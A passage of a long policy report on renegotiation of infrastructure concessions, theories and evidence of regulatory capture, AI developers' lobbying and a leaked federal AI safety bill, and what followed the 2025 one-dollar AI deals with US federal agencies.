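where ν is the chance that the operator has low costs, ε is an economic shock (positive if it helps the operator), π is the chance of successful enforcement for a given amount of spending, and θ is the quality of the country's institutions. Suppose half of operators have high costs, there is no shock, and θπ is 0.6. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A shock that leaves 70% of operators with high costs raises it to 28%. If enforcement instead weakens so that θπ falls to 0.3, the probability is 35%.

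In the model of government-led renegotiation, an election takes place during the contract. A new government may offer a struggling operator a deal that increases output without making the operator worse off. There is also a small probability that it breaks the contract and takes the operator's profits. A re-elected government is assumed to leave the contract alone, so the link between elections and renegotiation is partly an assumption of the model.

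Both studies follow each contract year by year, so the marginal effects are changes in the probability of renegotiation in a given year. To deal with endogeneity, the government-led study uses instrumental variables, which are factors that influence the choice of a clause but should not affect renegotiation in any other way. For a Brazilian water contract signed in 1997, the instruments for a price cap are the share of the other countries' water contracts that had price caps at that time, and the same share for transport contracts. The idea is that Brazil may have followed an international fashion for price caps that had nothing to do with corruption in Brazil or the operator's bargaining skills. Guasch and colleagues acknowledge that a few large water companies worked in many countries, so these companies' habits could affect both the fashion and the renegotiations.

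With these instruments, a price cap raised the yearly probability of a government-led renegotiation by 12 to 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 points in the basic version without them. Competitive bidding raised the probability by 10 to 12 points and a minimum income guarantee raised it by 4 to 5. Wholly private finance lowered it by 12 to 14 points and investment requirements lowered it by 3 to 6. These effects are large, given that governments initiated only about 7 renegotiations per 100 contract-years in the data.

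In the two studies, price caps, income guarantees, elections and economic slumps were associated with more renegotiation, whether led by firms or by governments. Investment requirements and private finance were associated with more firm-led renegotiation but less government-led renegotiation. *Corruption and concession renegotiations* (Guasch and Straub, 2009) reports the same pattern for corruption.

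The studies' best-known advice is to have a regulator in place before awarding a concession. The results for firm-led renegotiation support this, but those for government-led renegotiation are weaker than Guasch and colleagues suggest. They write that a regulator reduced government-led renegotiation in most versions of the analysis, by about half as much as in the firm-led study. But in their table of seven basic versions, one shows a statistically significant reduction, one a significant increase, and five no significant effect. They also do not use an instrument for the presence of a regulator, although a government that sets one up first may simply be more careful about contracts in general.

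The effect of elections is also hard to isolate. Of the government-led renegotiations, 79% came after the first national election in the life of the contract, while firm-led ones were spread fairly evenly. An election in the previous year raised the probability by about 4 percentage points in most versions of the regression. This is consistent with new governments reopening their predecessors' deals, but 43 of the 94 government-led renegotiations took place in Mexico in 1995 or Brazil in 1999. Both countries had held national elections the year before and had just been through a sharp devaluation. The regressions control for economic growth, and Guasch and colleagues found a similar pattern for exchange-rate shocks, but it is hard to separate the effects of politics and economic crisis using two episodes.

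### Later counts and the case of Chile

GI Hub, the infrastructure research centre set up by the G20 countries, studied 146 public-private partnerships around the world that secured their finance between 2005 and 2015. The parties had renegotiated 48 of them, or 33%, and the rate in transport was 42%. Renegotiation came after 3.6 years on average. Most of the projects were still young, and the share renegotiated rose from about 20% by the fourth year to 45% by the tenth, so the overall 33% depends a lot on when the researchers stopped counting.

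The GI Hub results differ from Guasch's on who requested renegotiation and who gained from it. In the GI Hub data, governments and companies initiated renegotiations equally often, and tariffs rose in 13 cases and fell in 10. In Guasch's data, tariff increases outnumbered cuts by more than three to one. The GI Hub projects are too few, and too different from Guasch's, to show that operators had lost their advantage, but they suggest that the heavily one-sided results of the 1990s were not inevitable.

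Guasch and colleagues now look too optimistic about renegotiation in rich countries. They thought courts and other institutions there enforced contracts so well that theorists could treat it as secondary. Europe and Latin America were the two regions with significant numbers of renegotiations in the GI Hub study. In Portugal, one renegotiation replaced the entire payment mechanism and another reduced the scope of a highway. In the Netherlands, the parties to one project changed the tunnelling works because of unexpected ground conditions.

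Counts of renegotiations in a single country can differ enormously. Guasch's data show that only 10 of 123 Chilean contracts, or 8%, were renegotiated, while Engel and colleagues count 47 of 50 Chilean concessions by 2006. Both figures can be right because they cover different sectors and periods. Of Guasch's 123 contracts, 81 were in energy and 12 in telecoms, where renegotiation was rare everywhere. Only 27 were in transport, and the parties had renegotiated 6 of those, or 22%. The later count covers public works such as highways and includes several more years of changes. Engel and colleagues also study extra works that both sides wanted, such as the Santiago storm drains, which a researcher looking mainly for broken promises could easily treat differently.

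The choice of sectors changes other countries' figures too. Leaving out telecoms raises the renegotiation rate from 36% to 65% in Brazil and from 6.5% to 27% in Peru. A single decision can also affect many contracts. In 2012, the Brazilian government unilaterally changed electricity tariffs, which led to renegotiations across the country's power projects. These projects made up 11% of GI Hub's Latin American sample.

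The figure "30% of concessions are renegotiated" means little without the sector, the age of the contracts and the definition of renegotiation. For long-term transport and water contracts, the evidence supports a rate closer to half, and possibly far higher over the full life of a contract.

### Bad faith, bad luck or bad drafting?

Guasch thinks that so much renegotiation so soon after signing strongly suggests opportunism, along with seriously flawed contracts and regulation. But frequent, early renegotiation doesn't prove bad faith on its own, because a bad traffic forecast for a new road or a badly written clause will also show up within a year or two of opening.

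The best evidence of opportunism by operators comes from individual bids. In 1999, Azurix won the right to supply water in part of the province of Buenos Aires with a bid that Guasch puts at $277 million. The other three bids were $15 million, $10 million and $8 million. Azurix soon asked to renegotiate, the province refused, and the company abandoned the concession in 2002. In Peru, a company bid the equivalent of $485 million for four electricity distributors whose assets the regulator valued at about $240 million when it set tariffs. The company later asked the regulator to base tariffs on the price it had paid. The regulator refused, and the government took the distributors back in 2002.

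Other governments agreed to ease the winning bidder's terms. In 1996, a consortium offered $1.5 billion for 80% of Mexico's Northeast Railway, three times the next bid, and then said it couldn't raise the money. The government secretly agreed to sell the consortium 55% for $700 million, about a third less per percentage point, without going back to the other bidders. In 2001, the winning bidder for Lima's airport promised the state 47% of gross revenue and more than $1 billion of investment, but the parties relaxed both terms in 2003.

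The winner's curse could also explain the high bids in these cases. Azurix and the Peruvian bidder both lost their concessions, which would be surprising if they had bid high as a deliberate strategy. Guasch also chose the cases to illustrate aggressive bidding, so they can't be used to estimate how common it was.

Operators had good reason to expect governments to negotiate. Of 2,485 private infrastructure projects in developing countries between 1990 and 2001, governments or operators cancelled only 48, and 19 of those were Mexican toll roads. Guasch suggests that governments feared a failed concession would hurt them politically. Rescues could be expensive. Guasch and colleagues report that Mexico's 1997 bailout of its programme of 52 highways cost between $7 billion and $12 billion, or 1% to 1.7% of GDP.

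Poor drafting explains some of the other cases. Many contracts promised the operator "financial equilibrium", meaning enough revenue to cover running costs, taxes and depreciation and leave a fair return on its investment. Suppose an operator has invested 1,000 and a fair return is 12%, or 120 a year. It collects 400 from customers and has 300 in costs, taxes and depreciation, leaving 100. It asks for a 5% tariff increase to make up the missing 20. The shortfall could be due to a devaluation, wasteful management or an unrealistic bid, and a vague clause gives the operator an argument in each case. Guasch found that contracts rarely tied the promise to the costs of an efficient company. Where they did, the parties often disagreed about what those costs were. An operator that uses such a clause may be opportunistic, but it is also using a right that the government gave it.

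Economic shocks are easier to identify. Infrastructure companies usually borrow in dollars and collect revenue in local currency, so a devaluation can ruin an honest operator. Higher costs were the most common cause in GI Hub's 48 cases, accounting for 17. Changes in policy or regulation and changes in tariffs or payments accounted for 9 each, and wrong demand forecasts for 5. In Jordan, more passengers used Queen Alia airport than predicted, and the parties agreed to a large increase in investment. In India, delays in acquiring land and rights of way, which is typically the government's responsibility, raised the cost of highways and led to disputes. But a company's stated reason isn't always its real one, and an opportunistic operator would also claim that its costs had risen.

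A government's bad faith is sometimes easier to see than a company's, because a mayor who refuses an automatic tariff increase has to do so openly, while a company can hide its intentions behind cost figures that officials can't check. Case studies may therefore make governments look more opportunistic than companies, and companies look more unlucky than they were.

None of these data sets classifies renegotiations by motive, so there is no reliable figure for the share that was opportunistic. Guasch's evidence shows that competitive bids poorly predicted what the public would eventually pay and receive. It is weaker evidence that firms planned this, but some probably did, given the extreme bids, the very early requests to renegotiate and governments' reluctance to let projects fail.

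### Disclosure and safety duties

None of these studies measured what happened to disclosure or safety duties. Guasch's definition of renegotiation includes changes to service standards and coverage targets, but the results table covers only money, investment and contract length. The studies by Guasch and colleagues analyse whether a contract was renegotiated and who asked for it. GI Hub recorded changes in tariffs, construction scope and duration. Guasch planned a second phase of research on efficiency, coverage and service quality, which would have come closer to measuring changes in these duties.

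The investment duties are the closest comparison to a duty to test a product or publish the results. Like those duties, they cost the operator money, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as families still waiting for a water connection. Operators won delays to their investment duties in 69% of renegotiations and reductions in 62%, which is some reason to worry about testing and publication duties too. But testing and reporting usually cost far less than laying pipes, so an operator short of money would gain less by getting rid of them.

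The counts also miss any duty that lapsed because a regulator stopped enforcing it.

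## How do officials come to serve the firm they oversee?

Officials can stop enforcing a water company's duty to repair its pipes even if nobody changes the contract. Researchers have several explanations for this, and checking each one means looking for different evidence.

### Explanations of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can do things for an industry that no firm can do for itself, such as keeping out competitors by law. One of Stigler's examples is the US quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery that opened.

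Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses only a little, and learning about import quotas and campaigning against them takes time. A refiner has far more at stake, so Stigler's theory predicts that rules will favour the groups that gain most from them and can organise most easily. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were tighter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from trucks, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, which would be expected even if governments cared only about wear on the highways.

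This theory leaves out the individual official, who may know things the legislature doesn't. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in 1991, and Dal Bó (2006) uses their approach in a review of research on capture. In the model, an agency oversees a firm on behalf of a legislature and sometimes finds evidence of the firm's true costs. The agency can hide this evidence but can't invent it. The firm will reward the agency for hiding evidence that would lead the legislature to cut the firm's prices.

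The same reasoning applies to AI testing. Suppose a testing office finds a fault that would cost a developer 10 to fix. The developer would give up to 10 for the office's silence, but it has to use indirect favours, which are worth only half as much to the officials as they cost the developer. The officials can therefore gain at most 5, so the legislature can keep them honest by paying a bonus of more than 5 for each fault they prove. It can also reduce what the developer stands to lose, for instance by sharing the cost of the repair.

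In this model, officials can sell their silence only about facts that nobody else can discover. Publishing the test results, or having a second team examine the same AI model, removes that opportunity. A developer also has no reason to reward an office that is too poorly staffed to find any faults.

Officials may favour a firm in the hope of a later job. Nobody has to offer one explicitly, because officials can see which of their former colleagues the industry has hired. *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners at the US patent office granted considerably more patents to the firms that later employed them. The result could have been different, since officials might also impress future employers by being strict and competent. Patent examiners decide large numbers of similar applications, which makes favouritism easier to measure than in an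 office that tests a few dozen AI models. Dal Bó's review covers the evidence on this "revolving door", but treats it as one of several channels of influence, including lobbying with information and coercive pressure.

James Kwak's theory of cultural capture holds that officials may favour an industry without any reward, because they identify with its people, belong to the same social networks, or look up to its experts and executives, as Wei, Ezell and colleagues summarise it in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Kwak applied the theory to financial regulators, but the idea is much older. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

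Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from honest persuasion. An official may agree with a developer about a safety test because they admire the developer too much or because the developer is right.

### What counts as proof

Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as evidence that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it shows only what one interested lawyer predicted. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they set a standard of proof with three parts:

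- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

An industry's gain from a rule isn't enough to show capture, because almost any rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American case to capture is probably the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Even there, they see reason to question the evidence. In their book's conclusion, they cite Dal Bó's review on how weak the evidence for capture is in general.

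The first part of the standard is especially difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the laws Congress has passed as one possible measure of it. This works well for an agency with a clear law to enforce, but less well if the industry influenced the law or if there is no law yet, as with much of frontier AI.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. The standard works particularly badly for cultural capture, because an official who comes to share a firm's outlook without any effort by the firm would not count as captured, even if the public loses just as much.

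Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains overall. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. A testing office that softened some of its findings could still be worth having if it also caught faults that nobody else would have found.

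### Bribes and renegotiation at Odebrecht

Guasch and Straub found a statistical link between corruption and renegotiation, but they used general measures of corruption. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) uses much more direct evidence from Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that bribed about 600 politicians and public servants in ten Latin American countries. From 2006, a separate department handled the bribes, with its own bookkeeping and communications systems. In 2016, 77 current and former Odebrecht executives signed plea agreements with American, Swiss and Brazilian authorities.

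Campos and colleagues used court documents, company reports and investigative journalism to find out which projects involved bribes and how much costs grew after renegotiation. They found bribes in 62 of the 88 projects they studied in eight countries outside Brazil, and in 72 of the 105 they studied in Brazil.

| Average cost growth after renegotiation | With bribes | Without bribes |
|---|---|---|
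| Eight countries, weighted by project size | 70.8% | 5.6% |
| Eight countries, every project counted equally | 59.1% | 16.3% |
| Eight countries, weighted, using only legal documents to identify bribes | 84.9% | 10.9% |
| Brazil, weighted by project size | 18.9% | 4.1% |

Costs grew more on projects with bribes by every measure, but the size of the gap varies a lot. The 70.8% figure depends heavily on Argentina, where Odebrecht had only six projects, five of them with bribes. Those six projects account for more than half of the cost growth in the eight countries.

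The bribes may not have caused the whole gap. Odebrecht chose which projects to pay bribes on, and it may have picked those with more room for expensive additions. Journalists and prosecutors may also have looked harder for bribes where costs had risen sharply.

The documents show that Odebrecht paid bribes to get better terms in a renegotiation in 30 of the 62 projects and to rig the original bidding in 46. In many projects it did both. For one road in Peru, Odebrecht asked a regional governor to raise the official cost estimate before the auction. The governor said the finance ministry wouldn't allow it, but promised to increase the project's value in a later renegotiation. The parties then renegotiated eight times, and the cost rose from $106 million to $161 million.

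Odebrecht also bribed people whose job was to prevent this. Peruvian law required an arbitration panel to approve an extra $28.3 million for another highway, and prosecutors said Odebrecht paid two of the panel's members. On a third road, it paid arbitrators who ruled on its disputes with the state, and won 10 of 13 cases.

Odebrecht's profits from bribery were surprisingly small, at about 2% of the final cost of the projects that involved bribes. The bribes themselves came to less than 1%. Campos and colleagues suggest that competition forced Odebrecht to bid below cost and recover the difference later, as in Engel and colleagues' model. If so, much of the cost growth arose because the winning bids had understated the real cost of the work.

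Plea agreements are about the strongest evidence available for the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. But in nine projects, Odebrecht paid because an official threatened to block the work, so officials weren't always the ones being corrupted.

### How AI developers influence policy

None of the evidence on AI below involves bribery. It mostly concerns lobbying, expertise and personal contacts, which are legal and often useful.

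Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Few were concerned about the problem Stigler described, in which large firms use strict rules to keep out small ones. One economist thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway.

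In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting as an important way for companies to gain influence, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, control of information in 9, and status, which is part of Kwak's theory, in 7. One expert said that elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

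These numbers reflect what a small group of informed people noticed, not how often each channel changed a policy. The interviewer gave them a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before most of the government deals described earlier.

Since then, frontier developers have spent much more on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million, about the same as in previous years. Anthropic spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter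 alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The newer companies are catching up with the established ones but haven't overtaken most of them.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups don't have to disclose their donors. The total includes gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic, and from individuals such as Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen.

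All this spending is good evidence that the industry is trying to influence policy, but it doesn't show that policy has changed or that it would have been stricter without the money. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion than Wei's interviewees did. They count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, often accompanied by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But a mechanism can operate without succeeding, so the count can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence of what changed as a result.

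The evidence on staff moves is mostly individual cases. Wei's interviewees mentioned a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. This suggests that Microsoft had good access, but not that the access changed any decisions.

Two interviewees independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral. According to Wei and colleagues, O then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some of its requirements. The company's intent and action are fairly clear, and the earlier draft of the law could serve as a rough but contestable measure of the public interest. It is less clear that the lobbying changed the French government's position, because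 France had its own reasons to protect a national AI company and might have taken the same position anyway. O had also left office before Mistral existed, so the prospect of a job there can't have influenced O's decisions as a minister. The case is therefore better evidence that former officials have useful contacts than that the hope of a job corrupts current officials.

Governments also depend on developers for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for answers, although those companies have a stake in them. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel writes that AI regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. Borrowing staff from industry helps, but it also creates a revolving door.

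A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. In another example, former government cybercrime officials who had gone to work for a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress a mix of helpful information and points that suited their employer at a hearing. A listener without the same expertise would find it hard to separate the two.

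### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

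Under the bill, independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the kinds of conditions that governments attach to AI deals.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of the House introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the two bills override state laws in similar ways, but Anthropic's has no licensing or standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would require the court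 to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim does think the draft handles companies' security and the risks of automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had been promoting the ideas for months and that policymakers wanted to see them as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that it didn't include everything the company wanted. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them.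 The October draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as rigorous, and critics deny that it does.

The draft doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Anthropic clearly acted, since it wrote the text and gave it to legislators. But the standard requires that an industry knowingly push policy away from the public interest, and Anthropic may sincerely believe that the bill would serve the public. How to measure the public interest is also disputed. Existing state laws are one candidate, but the FRONTIER Act would override many of them. Most importantly, circulating a draft did not in itself change any policy. The case for capture would be much stronger if Congress passed the bill with the weak rules for evaluators intact, and records showed that members had preferred stricter rules before Anthropic approached them.

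The leak may have limited the company's influence. Anthropic promised changes within days of the text's publication. It had less reason to do so when only a few congressional offices had seen it.

### When the government is customer, promoter and overseer

A government can have its own reasons to go easy on a firm, though theories of capture usually start with a firm that wants something from an official. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. An agency that brings in money from drilling has a reason to approve more of it, even without pressure from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that year, one columnist called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in this case but don't treat it as proved.

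A government that buys AI has even more roles. Suppose its testing office finds that a model can help users make a dangerous pathogen. Another department has moved 50,000 staff onto the same model and would have to suspend it. The economy ministry is negotiating with the developer over a new data centre and doesn't want bad headlines. Both ask the testing office to delay its report. If the government also owned shares in the developer, the report would cost it money directly.

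The developer has done nothing here, so this isn't capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. But the public still doesn't get the report, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from capture. The promoter's role also gives lobbyists an argument. Wei's interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interests to win better treatment for local AI companies.

The U.S. Commerce Department promotes American business and also houses CAISI, the office that tests frontier models. Anthropic's draft would make the department responsible for asking a court to block a dangerous model. The department might do this well, but it would have to act against a company whose success it also promotes.

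### Divided firms, scarce expertise and powerful states

Developers often want different things, which makes it harder for them to capture a government together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. When companies disagree, officials can check one company's claims against another's. This protects a legislature more than it protects an agency that already depends on a single supplier. But rivals may agree on some points, such as keeping their test results private, and then officials hear only one side.

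Officials also need expertise that industry has. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A government office can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Academics are only a partial alternative, because many rely on companies for funding or computing power. A government that refused all help from industry would avoid one kind of capture but might write rules that don't work.

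A government can also dominate a company. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft but describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. On this reading, Anthropic wanted courts to decide because it feared that officials would abuse a power to block models. Leaving the decision to courts would protect a developer from a vindictive official, but it would also make it harder for a conscientious one to stop a dangerous model. If the state forced a developer to drop its use limits, that would not be capture, but the public might still lose a safeguard.

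Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a central AI regulator would invite capture by other interests as well as by AI companies. Advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities, banks and media companies, among others. These groups are well organised and could press a regulator to restrict AI for their own protection, much as the railways pressed for restrictions on trucks. The argument is plausible, so strict rules don't prove that a regulator is independent.

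Ball proposes that developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. But if developers can choose who certifies them, Bullock's objection to Anthropic's evaluators applies too, because the most lenient body may attract the most business. Officials would then have to withdraw that body's authorisation, and developers would have strong reason to lobby them not to.

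## What happened when one-dollar AI deals with US agencies ended?

In August and September 2025, four frontier AI developers offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The offers came through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates one set of terms with a supplier for the whole government. Three of the four offers were due to end by the autumn of 2026, so they are an early test of the prediction that a buyer who starts with a low price will face worse terms later.

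### The 2025 offers

OpenAI offered the first of these deals. GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 for one year. Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the orders, says on its page *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* that the deal included unlimited use of the advanced models for only 60 days, after which agencies could buy credits for them.

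Six days later, Anthropic offered up to a year of Claude for $1. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. GSA described that offer as valid through 2026, although the press later reported that it would end on 30 September. xAI charged $0.42 per agency for its Grok models, for 18 months ending in March 2027. An agency could buy all four for less than $3.

Sources differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user. GSA's original announcement gives the price as "$1 Per Agency", and Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* also lists it per organisation. But a GSA web page from August 2026 and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) both list $1 per user. The terms from Carahsoft, the reseller, are probably closest to the contract, and they still gave a price per organisation for the period up to 30 September 2026. The difference hardly matters, since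 an agency with 1,000 staff would have paid either $1 or $1,000. The choice of models mattered more, because Carahsoft's terms covered only Haiku and Sonnet and left out Opus, Anthropic's largest model when the offer began.

Smaller companies had trouble matching these prices. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform, filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office in August 2025, as Bell reports in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*.

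### Access, use and habit

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which made it available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Because the price was a flat dollar, agencies had no financial reason to leave anyone out, so the 3.4 million figure doesn't show how many people used the tools. OpenAI has given about the same number for users and for people with access. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million government users, and a few weeks later OpenAI wrote in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that more than one million government employees had access.

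The best evidence of actual use comes from Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), which reports that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026, and that usage across federal civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year. Anthropic gives no starting figures, so the eightfold rise could be to 8,000 users or to 400,000.

GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, or roughly $400 for each person with access. That saving is real only if agencies would otherwise have paid more to give as many people the same tools, and many agencies probably wouldn't have.

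Critics expected the low prices to cause problems for agencies later. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned in the month of the first deals that the government could become reliant on a few companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, argued in more detail in a March 2026 paper that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk, while the running costs, dependence and loss of bargaining power come later. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote in a passage quoted by FedScoop. Tillipman advised agencies to secure good terms, and the ability to walk away, while the promotional prices still applied. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about suppliers who bid below cost to win later business.

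The dependence Tillipman describes comes mostly from habit. An agency has technical lock-in if it has built software around one model and would have to rebuild it for another. Tillipman thinks the OneGov deals may not have caused much of this, but staff have saved their projects in a particular tool and got used to working with it. Suppose 50,000 employees each need four hours to adjust to a new one. The agency would lose 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, even if the new tool were free and just as good.

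However, people may get used to having an AI assistant without caring much which one it is. This habit makes it harder for an agency to stop buying AI, but gives no single developer power over the agency. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency cancelled all its AI contracts, its staff might therefore use personal accounts, without the protections in those contracts.

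### Microsoft's free security upgrades

Federal agencies had accepted a similar offer a few years earlier. In 2021, after Russian hackers stole data from several agencies, the White House asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. According to a ProPublica investigation, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered agencies its G5 licence free for up to a year. The G5 includes advanced security tools and costs nearly 60% more than the G3 licence that many federal employees had. Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell the upgrade, without much success.

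Fewer agencies than Microsoft wanted had taken up an earlier free trial of a single security tool, so this time it sent consultants to work inside agencies, install the upgrades and train the staff. Former employees told ProPublica that the aim was to make the products hard to remove, and that a vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' security products, which left the agencies with fewer alternatives at renewal.

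According to former salespeople, all Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every military service, paid for the G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too.

ProPublica interviewed eight former employees, most of them anonymous, and at least one now works for a competitor. Microsoft replied that it had acted on an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to leave, and that they stayed because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had evaluated several vendors' products, but wouldn't name them. The renewals alone don't show how much lock-in contributed, since a product can be both good and hard to leave, but there is stronger evidence that Microsoft planned for lock-in. Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies*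 (2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission later opened an inquiry into the company's bundling of products.

### What replaced the one-dollar deals

A month before the three offers were due to end, GSA had not announced a plan for renewing them. The companies then took different approaches.

| Developer | 2025 price | Terms as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until 31 December 2028 |
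| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Original offer, which runs until March 2027 |

OpenAI's 27-month agreement took effect on 1 October 2026. It replaced the flat price with a half-price charge for each token, the small unit of text developers use to measure usage. OpenAI also waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month.

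Anthropic extended its one-dollar offer from 10 August to the end of September, and then to the end of October. On 27 October it announced a 40% discount on usage, with no minimum spend. Both companies also opened their new discounts to state and local governments.

Google kept its price at 47 cents. Its first extension lapsed on 15 November, and GSA's website showed a second one two days later, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). The reseller had told customers on its Gemini page that they would have to renew at a per-user price, so Google may only have postponed an increase.

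GSA also began charging agencies for its own AI platform, USAi, which had been free. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use, as Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

### What an agency might pay

Before the one-dollar deal, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The table below applies the old and new terms to an agency with 1,000 users. The levels of use are invented and are given as the monthly cost per person before the discount.

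| Terms | Use per person per month, before discount | Agency's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Any | $191,000 |
| One-dollar deal | Any, without extra credits | $1 |
| From October 2026 | $5 | $30,000 |
| From October 2026 | $20 | $120,000 |
| From October 2026 | $500 for 100 people, $5 for the other 900 | $327,000 |

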